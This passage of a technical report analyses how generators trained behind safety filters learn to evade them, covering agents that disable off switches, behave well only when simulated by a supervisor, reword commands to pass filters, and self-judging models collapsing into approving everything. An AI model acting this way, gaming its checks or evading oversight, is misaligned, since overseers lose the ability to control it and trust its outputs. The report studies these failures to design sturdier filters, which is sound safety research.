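| Unlimited free retries | 0.5 | 1.0 | Shortcuts |
| Accepted samples only, their mean as baseline | 0.5 | 1.0 | Shortcuts |
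| Accepted samples only, no baseline | 0.475 | 0.05 | Safe answers |
| Unlimited retries at 0.027 each | 0.472 | 0.46 | Safe answers |

### When the executed action differs from the proposed one

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a more general version of this problem, in which something changes an agent's actions before they take effect. This work goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which considered interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed alternative, and showed that some learning algorithms adapt to them and others do not. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to almost any kind of modification.

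They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add an action selection function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The policy the agent has learned is the virtual policy, and the distribution of actions that the system executes is the empirical policy:

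$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

A generator behind a filter fits this model, with the generator as the virtual policy. If the system refuses when the filter rejects an output, it executes output $y$ with probability $G(y)\,p(y)$ and otherwise refuses. If it retries until the filter accepts an output, it executes $y$ with probability $G(y)\,p(y)/\mathbb{E}[p]$. The action selection function can also depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere or reads a network's internal activations before letting it act.

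An agent can gain reward by avoiding modification in two ways, and Langlois and Everitt name an incentive for each. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer the environment toward states where modification is less constraining, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid modification in the current step, for example by choosing actions that do not trigger a constraint. The state incentive could lead a coding agent to change a configuration file so that the filter no longer checks later commands, and the policy incentive could lead it to reword a dangerous command so that it passes.

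Langlois and Everitt identify these incentives with influence diagrams, which are graphs of how decisions, states and rewards affect one another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, later redrew the diagram in *Discovering Agents* (2022). The original diagram treats the whole policy as a single decision and could suggest that the agent observes the modification before it acts. Kenton and colleagues also question how far such diagrams can establish incentives, since one diagram can fit systems with different incentives. The propositions and experiments below don't rely on the diagrams.

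### Algorithms that ignore the filter and algorithms that adapt to it

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest estimate. After the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The action selection function appears nowhere in this target. If the agent proposes one action and a supervisor substitutes another, the algorithm records the result under the substitute, so the intervention does not lower the estimate for the proposed action. The maximum over $a'$ also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the optimal policy for the environment without any modification. Q-learning thus learns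 what would be best if nobody intervened.

Their convergence proof requires training to execute every action repeatedly in every state. A filter that always blocks an action violates this condition. The estimate for that action then stays at its starting value, and if that value is high, the agent may keep proposing the action.

Sarsa is like Q-learning but uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the maximum value over actions. When actions can be modified, "next action" has two meanings, so Langlois and Everitt test two versions. Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's own policy and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system executed, so it accounts for modifications in later steps but ignores them in the current one. This gives it the adversarial state incentive without the adversarial policy incentive. In some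 environments, the equations for Empirical Sarsa have no solution.

Direct reward maximisers treat the environment as a black box. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and move toward those that earn more total reward. These methods adapt to anything that affects reward, including the filter, so both incentives apply.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) suggested that whether an algorithm ignores modification depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores modification.

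Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in the Simulation-Oversight environment, which resembles a safety test that an agent must pass before it may act. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it lands in the other. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, completing earns 2 and exploiting earns 3. Aborting earns −3 in either. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort.

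Langlois and Everitt also used two grid environments from Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, the agent walks to a goal past a point where a supervisor may stop it permanently, unless it first takes a detour to disable the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal gives the agent a small reward, but after the agent drinks it, 90% of its actions are replaced by random ones. To speed up training, they made this grid smaller and biased the random actions away from the goal.

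| Algorithm | Learned policy in Simulation-Oversight | Expected reward there (calculated from the payoffs) | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
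| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits there, behaves well in simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In Simulation-Oversight, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly attempted to exploit the real task and were caught. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the intervention and moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened. Always completing the task properly would have earned 1.8, more than any of these three policies. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well only when simulated, but they needed far more training data.

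Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. Similarly, in the running example, a generator trained only on accepted samples, with their mean reward as baseline, comes to propose only shortcuts, and the rejection rate climbs from 23% to 95%. Anyone who reads the rejection log will notice this increase, but a generator that has found the few shortcuts that always pass causes no rejections to notice. The first generator's advantage depends on someone acting on the log and on the filter blocking nearly every shortcut in the meantime.

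The grid results show the downside of ignoring modification. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they acted as if neither the supervisor's interruption nor their own impairment would happen. The Off-Switch result for Virtual Sarsa is also less stable than it appears in the table, since individual runs switched between strategies during training.

A developer can partly choose between these behaviours by deciding which action to record in the training data. If the developer records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If the developer records the proposed action, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment's response and adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposed action would have led Q-learning to avoid the whisky. This choice exists only when the modification depends on what the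 policy does in the current state, so it would not cover a supervisor who simulates the agent somewhere else.

### Where policy gradient falls

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which none of the four algorithms above uses. Langlois and Everitt tested a policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on one small problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and a modification that makes the system favour whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The best policy under this modification puts most of its probability on the action worth −1. Evolution strategies found this policy and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other algorithms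 and leave a precise account to future work.

When the filter judges each output separately, the generator can be trained by multiplying the log-probability gradient of each proposed output by the reward that followed. If rejected samples are included, the average update is the exact gradient of expected reward with the filter in place, as derived at the start of this section. The generator therefore learns to maximise reward given the filter, which includes adapting to the filter's errors. In an agent that acts over many steps, the update also reinforces an early step that weakens the filter, if more reward follows. Approval-based rewards, covered in a later section, aim to remove that effect.

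Dropping the rejected samples and subtracting the mean reward of the accepted ones makes policy gradient behave more like Q-learning. Both methods then rank outputs by their reward when executed, regardless of how often they pass the filter.

Policy gradient also ignores any influence the policy has through decisions made outside the recorded episode. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's simulated run is not part of the agent's episode, so the update would not credit the agent for behaving well in it. When the agent itself enters the simulation, exploiting earns more than completing, so the agent would learn to exploit there, get caught in reality and come to prefer the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa did. This is a prediction, since Langlois and Everitt did not run REINFORCE in that environment.

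When a filter replaces the proposed action with another, as robot filters often do, the developer must also decide which action to credit with the reward. The gradient of expected reward stays exact if the developer credits the proposed action. Crediting the substitute instead raises the probability of an action the generator did not choose, so the generator partly learns to imitate the filter and the update no longer follows that gradient.

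### What a permissive filter costs in performance

The filter in the running example lowers the generator's best achievable reward. With refusals, always proposing safe answers earns 0.475, while a filter that made no mistakes would allow 0.5. The difference comes entirely from false rejects. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related general result: a filter that intervenes only when necessary causes no loss in long-run performance compared with the best safe policy.

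The definition of "only when it must" starts with a set of failure states that the system must never enter, such as collisions. From some states outside this set, no policy can guarantee avoiding failure, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The remaining states form the maximal safe set, from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and passes every safe action unchanged. In an extended version of the paper, Oh and colleagues show that any policy that sometimes takes an unsafe action has a positive chance of eventual failure from some starting state, so no looser rule would work.

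They then treat the filter as part of the environment and train the task policy there. Their theorem has three parts:

- Every training episode stays in the safe set, whatever the policy proposes.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards and discounting also converges on the filtered one.
- If the trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward that any safe policy can earn.

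The third part holds because a perfect filter, across all possible proposals, outputs every safe action and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best proposal with the filter in place is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action without it. The equations that define the optimal value are the same in both cases, so the optimal value is too.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change, that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's dynamics and rewards are constant over time. It also places technical conditions on the state and action spaces. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* adds that the learning algorithm's own requirements, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold when the filter is active. The result concerns where training ends up, not how fast it gets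 there, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

The theory was tested on two simulated driving tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, a small car drives to a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the other, it circles quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car never violated a constraint in five training runs per task. A second filter, which required less computation, used a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. With either filter, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

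The simulated filter has its guarantee because these are simple tasks in which stopping is always safe. A filter on a language model has no comparable check. One that replaces unsafe outputs with a refusal can meet the definition of a perfect filter only if it never makes a mistake. The two kinds of mistake undermine different parts of the theorem. False rejects lower the reward a safe generator can reach, and false accepts remove the safety guarantee and give the generator something to exploit.

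Even a perfect filter doesn't make the generator safe by itself. An unsafe proposal earns the reward of the action the filter substitutes for it. If the filter replaces the shortcut with the safe answer, proposing either one earns 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor the safe answer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes two designs. Developers can treat the safeguard as part of the environment and train a policy that may still propose unsafe actions, or they can build it into the policy, which then assigns no probability to unsafe actions. Oh and colleagues use the first design, and their method requires the developer to deploy the policy with the filter it trained with.

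### Training the generator to stay away from the threshold

Real filters make mistakes, and Ball and Haupt propose a way to account for them when training a generator. Their classifier scores outputs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and the filter rejects those scored 0.5 or above. They argue that the usual approach, training the generator to avoid rejection, tends to gather its outputs near this threshold. An output scored 0.49 passes just as one scored 0.05 does, so there is no reason to lower a passing score further. If more useful answers to risky requests also look more unsafe, reward is highest just below the threshold. Small scoring errors have the greatest effect there, causing both false accepts and false rejects.

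A theorem supports this. Suppose that as an output's score rises, passing it becomes less valuable and rejecting it becomes more valuable, and that the developer has set the threshold where the two values are equal. The system's value is then lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it in either direction. The theorem depends on the score being informative, meaning that higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be unsafe.

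Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards distance from the threshold:

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, and $t$ is the unsafe score from the classifier, Llama Guard 2. Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, made up of 4,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then graded the whole system's output for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harm (0 to 3). A rejected output counted as harmless and received the lowest helpfulness score.

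The training moved scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, the share of outputs scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 was between 80% and 93% before training, depending on the model, and at least 97% for every model afterward. The table compares three versions of each model: the original, one trained on the helpfulness score alone, and one trained with Boundary Guidance.

| Model | Harm: original | Harm: helpfulness reward only | Harm: Boundary Guidance | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: helpfulness reward only | Helpfulness: Boundary Guidance |
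|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.71 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four models compared with the originals, and helpfulness rose or stayed about the same. But training on the helpfulness score alone achieved most of these gains for the three Qwen models, and adding the distance term clearly reduced harm only for Gemma. Ball and Haupt also trained on the distance term alone, which worked about as well for the three larger models. The smallest model began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40.

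The conclusion has other limits. Each score comes from a single training run. When Ball and Haupt used a different model to grade the versions trained on distance alone, harm still fell for all four, but helpfulness held up only for the largest. With two weaker classifiers in place of Llama Guard, both harm and helpfulness fell, with helpfulness dropping from 2.99 to 2.10 in one case. On plainly harmful prompts, Boundary Guidance made the three larger models both less harmful and less helpful. Ball and Haupt also did not train a model simply to avoid rejection, so the experiments don't directly test their claim that such training gathers outputs near the threshold.

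A more basic problem with the distance term is that it is symmetric, so an output scored at 0.99 earns the same bonus as one scored at 0.01. Ball and Haupt intend this, because the filter can easily reject a plainly unsafe output. But the generator can then earn reward by making unsafe outputs more blatantly unsafe, which is safe only while the filter is present.

The formula also adds $u$ whether or not the filter would reject the output. If $u$ were a pure task reward, this would favour the shortcut in the running example. Suppose the classifier scores the safe answer at 0.05 and the shortcut at 0.95. The safe answer's reward is then 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the shortcut's is 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45, so the generator would learn to propose shortcuts that the filter blocks. Setting $u$ to 0 for rejected outputs would reduce the shortcut's reward to 0.45, below the safe answer's. In Ball and Haupt's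 experiments, the helpfulness model may already have scored harmful replies lower, which would help explain why harm fell with that reward alone.

One of their own variants shows the risk. For prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe, they rewarded the generator for making its output look more unsafe, expecting the filter to catch it more easily. The filter rejected 305 outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 33 before training, but harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The model had become less likely to refuse, and some of its harmful answers got through, including tips for cheating on a maths exam.

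The main version of Boundary Guidance doesn't push responses to unsafe prompts in that direction, and the reduction in harm may mean that its generators mostly moved toward clearly safe outputs. The published scores can't confirm this because they measure the generator and filter together and count every rejection as harmless. A generator that refuses a harmful request gets the same score as one that writes a blatantly harmful answer for the filter to block. Grading the generator's outputs with the filter switched off would distinguish these cases. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens if a developer trains the generator with one classifier and deploys it with another.

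## When one model both generates and judges

Using one language model for both steps saves the memory and computation of a second model, but training on either step changes the weights that both use. The experiments in this section all concern verdicts about correctness, such as whether a maths answer is right, and none trained or tested a safety verdict. Formulas and running-example numbers without a cited source are again derivations.

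### Two ways to raise the model's own score

Some developers use the model's own verdict as the reward because they have no answer key for the task. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights and $p_\theta(y)$ the probability that the model approves output $y$. If an approved output earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is the average pass probability, and its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G_\theta}\big[p_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G_\theta}\big[p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(y)\big]$$

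Both terms raise the reward. The first changes the model's outputs by making it more likely to produce ones it approves of. The second makes the model more likely to approve the outputs it already produces, without changing them.

At the start of the running example, the average pass probability is 0.77. The first term's push on the generator's scores is +0.126 for safe answers, −0.144 for shortcuts and +0.018 for useless answers, so the model learns to stop proposing shortcuts. The second term pushes the verdict toward approval for all three kinds of output, because every approval earns a reward of 1. An outside task reward would instead push the filter to accept only outputs that earn more than a rejection.

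The second term can also raise the reward further. With the verdicts fixed, the best generator earns a reward of 0.95, because even a safe answer passes only 95% of the time. A model that approves everything earns 1.0 without changing its answers.

Standard policy-gradient training produces both terms if the update covers the sampled verdict. Masking the verdict's tokens deletes the second term.

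### Why a masked verdict still moves

Masking does not fully protect a verdict that shares weights with the generator, and a first-order approximation shows how the verdict moves. Suppose the model writes output $y$ for input $x$, and training updates only on the tokens of $y$. Let $z_\theta(x',y')$ be the log-odds that the model approves some other output $y'$ for input $x'$. For a small step, the change in those log-odds is approximately

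$$\Delta z(x',y') \approx \eta\,(R-b)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log G_\theta(y\mid x),\; \nabla_\theta\,z_\theta(x',y')\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the generator and the filter have separate weights, no weight has a nonzero entry in both gradients, so the inner product is zero. With shared weights it is usually nonzero, and the verdict can change even on outputs that never appeared in training. If the inner product is positive, reinforcing $y$ makes the model more likely to approve $y'$, and discouraging $y$ makes it less likely to.

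The inner product depends on the model, so it has to be measured before the formula can give the direction. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update, so for them the actual weight change should replace $\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log G_\theta$.

The effect of one update also doesn't predict the effect of a whole run. Suppose the model starts with a 5% probability of approving a shortcut, and each update moves the log-odds of approval by 0.01. After 1,000 updates in the same direction, the model approves either nearly every shortcut or almost none. If the direction varied at random, the probability would typically end up between about 4% and 7%.

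Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of movement in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths problems for 1,000 steps, rewarding only correct answers, then asked them to judge solutions written by a different model. Training changed the accuracy of these judgements by +0.4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, −4.6 in the 3-billion one and +4.4 in the 7-billion one. It therefore moved the verdicts of at least two models, in opposite directions, although no verdict was rewarded. Accuracy can also understate the movement, because a new false accept cancels a corrected false reject.

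### Always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts, and it got worse. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a banned word. A separate model turned each prompt into a checklist, the model being trained answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was based on the share of items it marked as satisfied. They scored the results with IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check.

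With no safeguards, the IFEval score of the model, Cohere's Command R7B, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse: the model answers yes to almost every item, poor responses earn high rewards, and the generator no longer gets a useful signal. They give two causes:

- **Correlated priors:** The responses the model finds easiest to write may also be the ones it judges with too much confidence. A verifier can therefore do well on a general test set and still misjudge the outputs it has to score.
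- **Gradient coupling:** The same update can raise the reward by improving responses or by making the verdict more permissive, and the objective does not favour one over the other. Dash and colleagues describe in words what the two-term gradient expresses.

In one of their control runs, they used the starting model as the verifier, so it had the same blind spots as the generator, but the reward no longer came from the weights being trained. The score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost exactly where it began. This suggests that the shared blind spots were enough to prevent improvement, while the coupling caused most of the damage. The control was only half as long as the collapsed run, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

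Their remedy has three parts. First, the model judges each item several times, and the votes determine the item's score. Second, the model trains as a verifier, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses when the votes are lopsided. At least 75% yes counts as a pass, and at most 37.5% yes counts as a fail. Third, a penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on responses that failed at least one item. It applies to every item in such a response that received a yes, even those the response satisfied, which may be why a heavier penalty gave a worse result.

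| Verifier used in training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
| The model itself, labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| The same with penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
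| A separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.41% |
| A separate 120-billion-parameter model | 200 | 84.00% |

The safeguarded runs improved on the starting model by 0.9 to 3.1 points. They lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still have worked at step 400. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which makes differences of a point or less hard to interpret. All four safeguarded runs used labelled examples, so none relied on the model's judgement alone.

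### When the outputs change to suit the verdict

Even with the second term removed, an unreliable verdict lets the generator raise its score by producing errors that the verifier tends to miss. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) separated this effect from a change in the verdict.

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

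Zhou then gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 questions, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from afterward. Its weights had not changed, so the answers must have become more convincing. Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after training, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

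A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so if a model is right 90% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 points. When Zhou allowed the model to reason normally, its accuracy was much higher and the gap between judged and actual accuracy shrank to between 9 and 13 points.

Zhou largely fixed the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. When verdicts from the commit-first procedure served as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout self-play.

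A small amount of outside information may also be enough to keep a model from losing accuracy when it trains on its own judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained for a long time on its own evaluations eventually lost accuracy sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 10% of prompts, or even 1%, prevented this.

### Training both roles on outside labels

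Sharing weights looks much better when the model's verdicts are trained than when they supply the reward. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to judge them. The model judged programs in pairs and gave each program a score, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. They ran each program against tests, rewarded the generator for passing them, and rewarded the verifier for scores that matched the test results.

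Joint training still collapsed in two ways. In the first, the verifier gave every program a middling score. Singh and colleagues prevented this by paying the verifier only for scores within 0.2 of the truth. If $s_i$ is the score for program $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for a pair is

$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|s_i-c_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|s_i-c_i|\big)$$

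Without the threshold, a verifier that estimates a program is as likely to be right as wrong earns 0.5 on average whatever score it gives, so the reward doesn't favor a score of 0 or 1 over 0.5. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average. In a version of the method that judged programs one at a time, removing the threshold also made the generator's performance collapse.

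In the second failure, the generator produced empty or plainly wrong programs, which were easy for the verifier to judge correctly. The pairing rule prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. The generator's tokens receive no credit for the verifier's reward, so the pressure to write such easily judged programs presumably reaches the generator through the shared weights. The generator's own reward may do little to counter it, because when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and their advantage is zero.

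With both safeguards, joint training beat ordinary reinforcement learning on generation alone. Both methods used eight samples per problem, but joint training used four of them for verification. The share of competitive programming problems solved at the first attempt was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. When the model chose the best of 16 programs, training on pairs beat training on single programs by 6.5 to 7.3 points. Singh and colleagues also tried training the verifier on programs that the starting model had written in advance. This worked less well on all three benchmarks, so a verifier seems to need practice on what the generator currently produces. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model trained for 150 steps.

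Chen and colleagues went further and rewarded verification alone. The model solved maths problems and a program checked the answers, but the model earned reward only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They balanced each training batch between correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives average accuracy at solving problems on six maths benchmarks.

| What training rewarded | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
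|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verification only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verification first, then generation | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only on verification scored within 1.5 points of models trained on generation and produced shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. Its verification accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the smallest model's rose by 16.7. At all three model sizes, alternating between the two goals worked better than rewarding both in every step. Chen and colleagues note that they tested only small models, mainly on maths.

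The first-order formula alone does not explain why verification training helped generation more reliably than the reverse. For a small step, training on either goal changes the other by $\eta\,\langle\nabla J_{\text{gen}},\nabla J_{\text{ver}}\rangle$, which is the same in both directions if the data are the same. The difference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the choice of training examples or how gradients change over 1,000 steps.

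### Gating the training data

Outside information can also enter through the selection of training data. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with putting it in the reward. One model acted as both a proposer, which wrote short Python programs, and a solver, which predicted their output. A gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from the program's true output or from how often the solver's own answers agreed with one another.

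Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid program outputs exactly one integer. The ranges in the table cover different rewards for the proposer.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
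| Off | True output | Below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the gate on, every reward tested led to learning, even a reward for agreement, which contains no information about the right answer. Without the gate, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same wrong answer every time. On Python, even the true-output reward failed without the gate, because the training data filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run.

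Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their second experiment limits that conclusion, because in the artificial language a solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy without a gate. The gate also uses outside information, since it depends on running the program. The results therefore compare two uses of outside information, and they support checking the data before training on it.

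The gate did not have to be perfect, but small leaks had effects that did not show up in held-out accuracy. With an agreement reward and a gate that let through 5% of invalid programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out Python problems barely changed. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a broader set of tests remained slightly above its starting level.

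All these runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not prevent the collapses. This fits the earlier calculation that KL penalties of the usual size barely restrain a filter.

### What carries over to safety

The two formulas apply to safety verdicts as well as correctness verdicts, because neither depends on what the model is judging. A model rewarded for its own safety approvals has the same incentive to approve everything. Generation training can also shift a masked safety verdict, though the maths results don't indicate how far or in which direction.

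The need for outside labels should carry over to safety too, but safety labels are harder to get. Singh and colleagues could run tests, and Chen and colleagues could compare answers with a key. No program can determine in general whether an action goes beyond what a user authorised, so a developer needs labels from people or another model. Errors in those labels become errors in the filter. The commit-first method has a similar limit, since it relies on two answers matching. A safety version might have the judge write down what the user has authorised before it reads the proposed action, but none of these experiments tested that.

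The finding that verification training improves generation is less likely to transfer. Checking a maths solution uses much of the same knowledge as writing one, but recognising that a command exceeds the user's permission may not help a model write better code. It might still lead the model to propose fewer such commands.

The consequences of errors also differ. Under the reward that Singh and colleagues use, the best verifier gives a high score to any program that is more likely right than wrong. With safety labels in place of test results, the same reward would favour approving an action with a 40% chance of being unsafe. To prevent this, a developer would have to penalise false accepts more heavily than false rejects.

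Accuracy is also a weaker measure for safety, because unsafe outputs can be rare. In the running example, a filter that approves everything judges 80% of proposals correctly. If shortcuts made up only 1% of proposals, it would judge 99% correctly while letting every shortcut through.

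## Training the filter on a safety reward of its own

If a filter's decisions should match the safety label, its reward must measure safety. The developer sets a penalty for each kind of error, collects labels, keeps task reward out of the filter's updates, and retrains the filter as the generator changes. As before, formulas and numbers in the running example are derived in this report unless the text credits a named work.

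### Setting the costs of the two errors

Let $h(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ is unsafe, given everything the filter can see. A false accept costs $c_{\text{accept}}$, a false reject costs $c_{\text{reject}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then costs $h\,c_{\text{accept}}$ on average and rejecting costs $(1-h)\,c_{\text{reject}}$, so the filter should accept when

$$h(y) < \frac{c_{\text{reject}}}{c_{\text{reject}} + c_{\text{accept}}}$$

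If a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The ratio depends on how bad the consequences are, so training data can't supply it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper about filters for documents that a language model retrieves, treats the ratio as a governance input and illustrates it with values from 1 to 20.

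The same work adds the option of escalating to a person. Suppose the penalty for a review is half the penalty for a false reject, and the reviewer always decides correctly. With the 20-to-1 ratio, the filter should accept an output if the probability that it is unsafe is below 2.5%, escalate between 2.5% and 50%, and reject above that.

Applying the rule requires a probability. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a common way to get one, in which the filter's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe" and the software compares the model's probability for "unsafe" with an adjustable threshold. This works only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the outputs it scores at 5% are unsafe. Developers often improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled data. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that this reduced calibration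 error for every model tested without changing any verdict.

Filters that reason before giving a verdict are harder to adjust. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such filter's scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them would change very few verdicts. Limiting false alarms to 1% left the filter with only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). A filter that wrote only a label was well calibrated.

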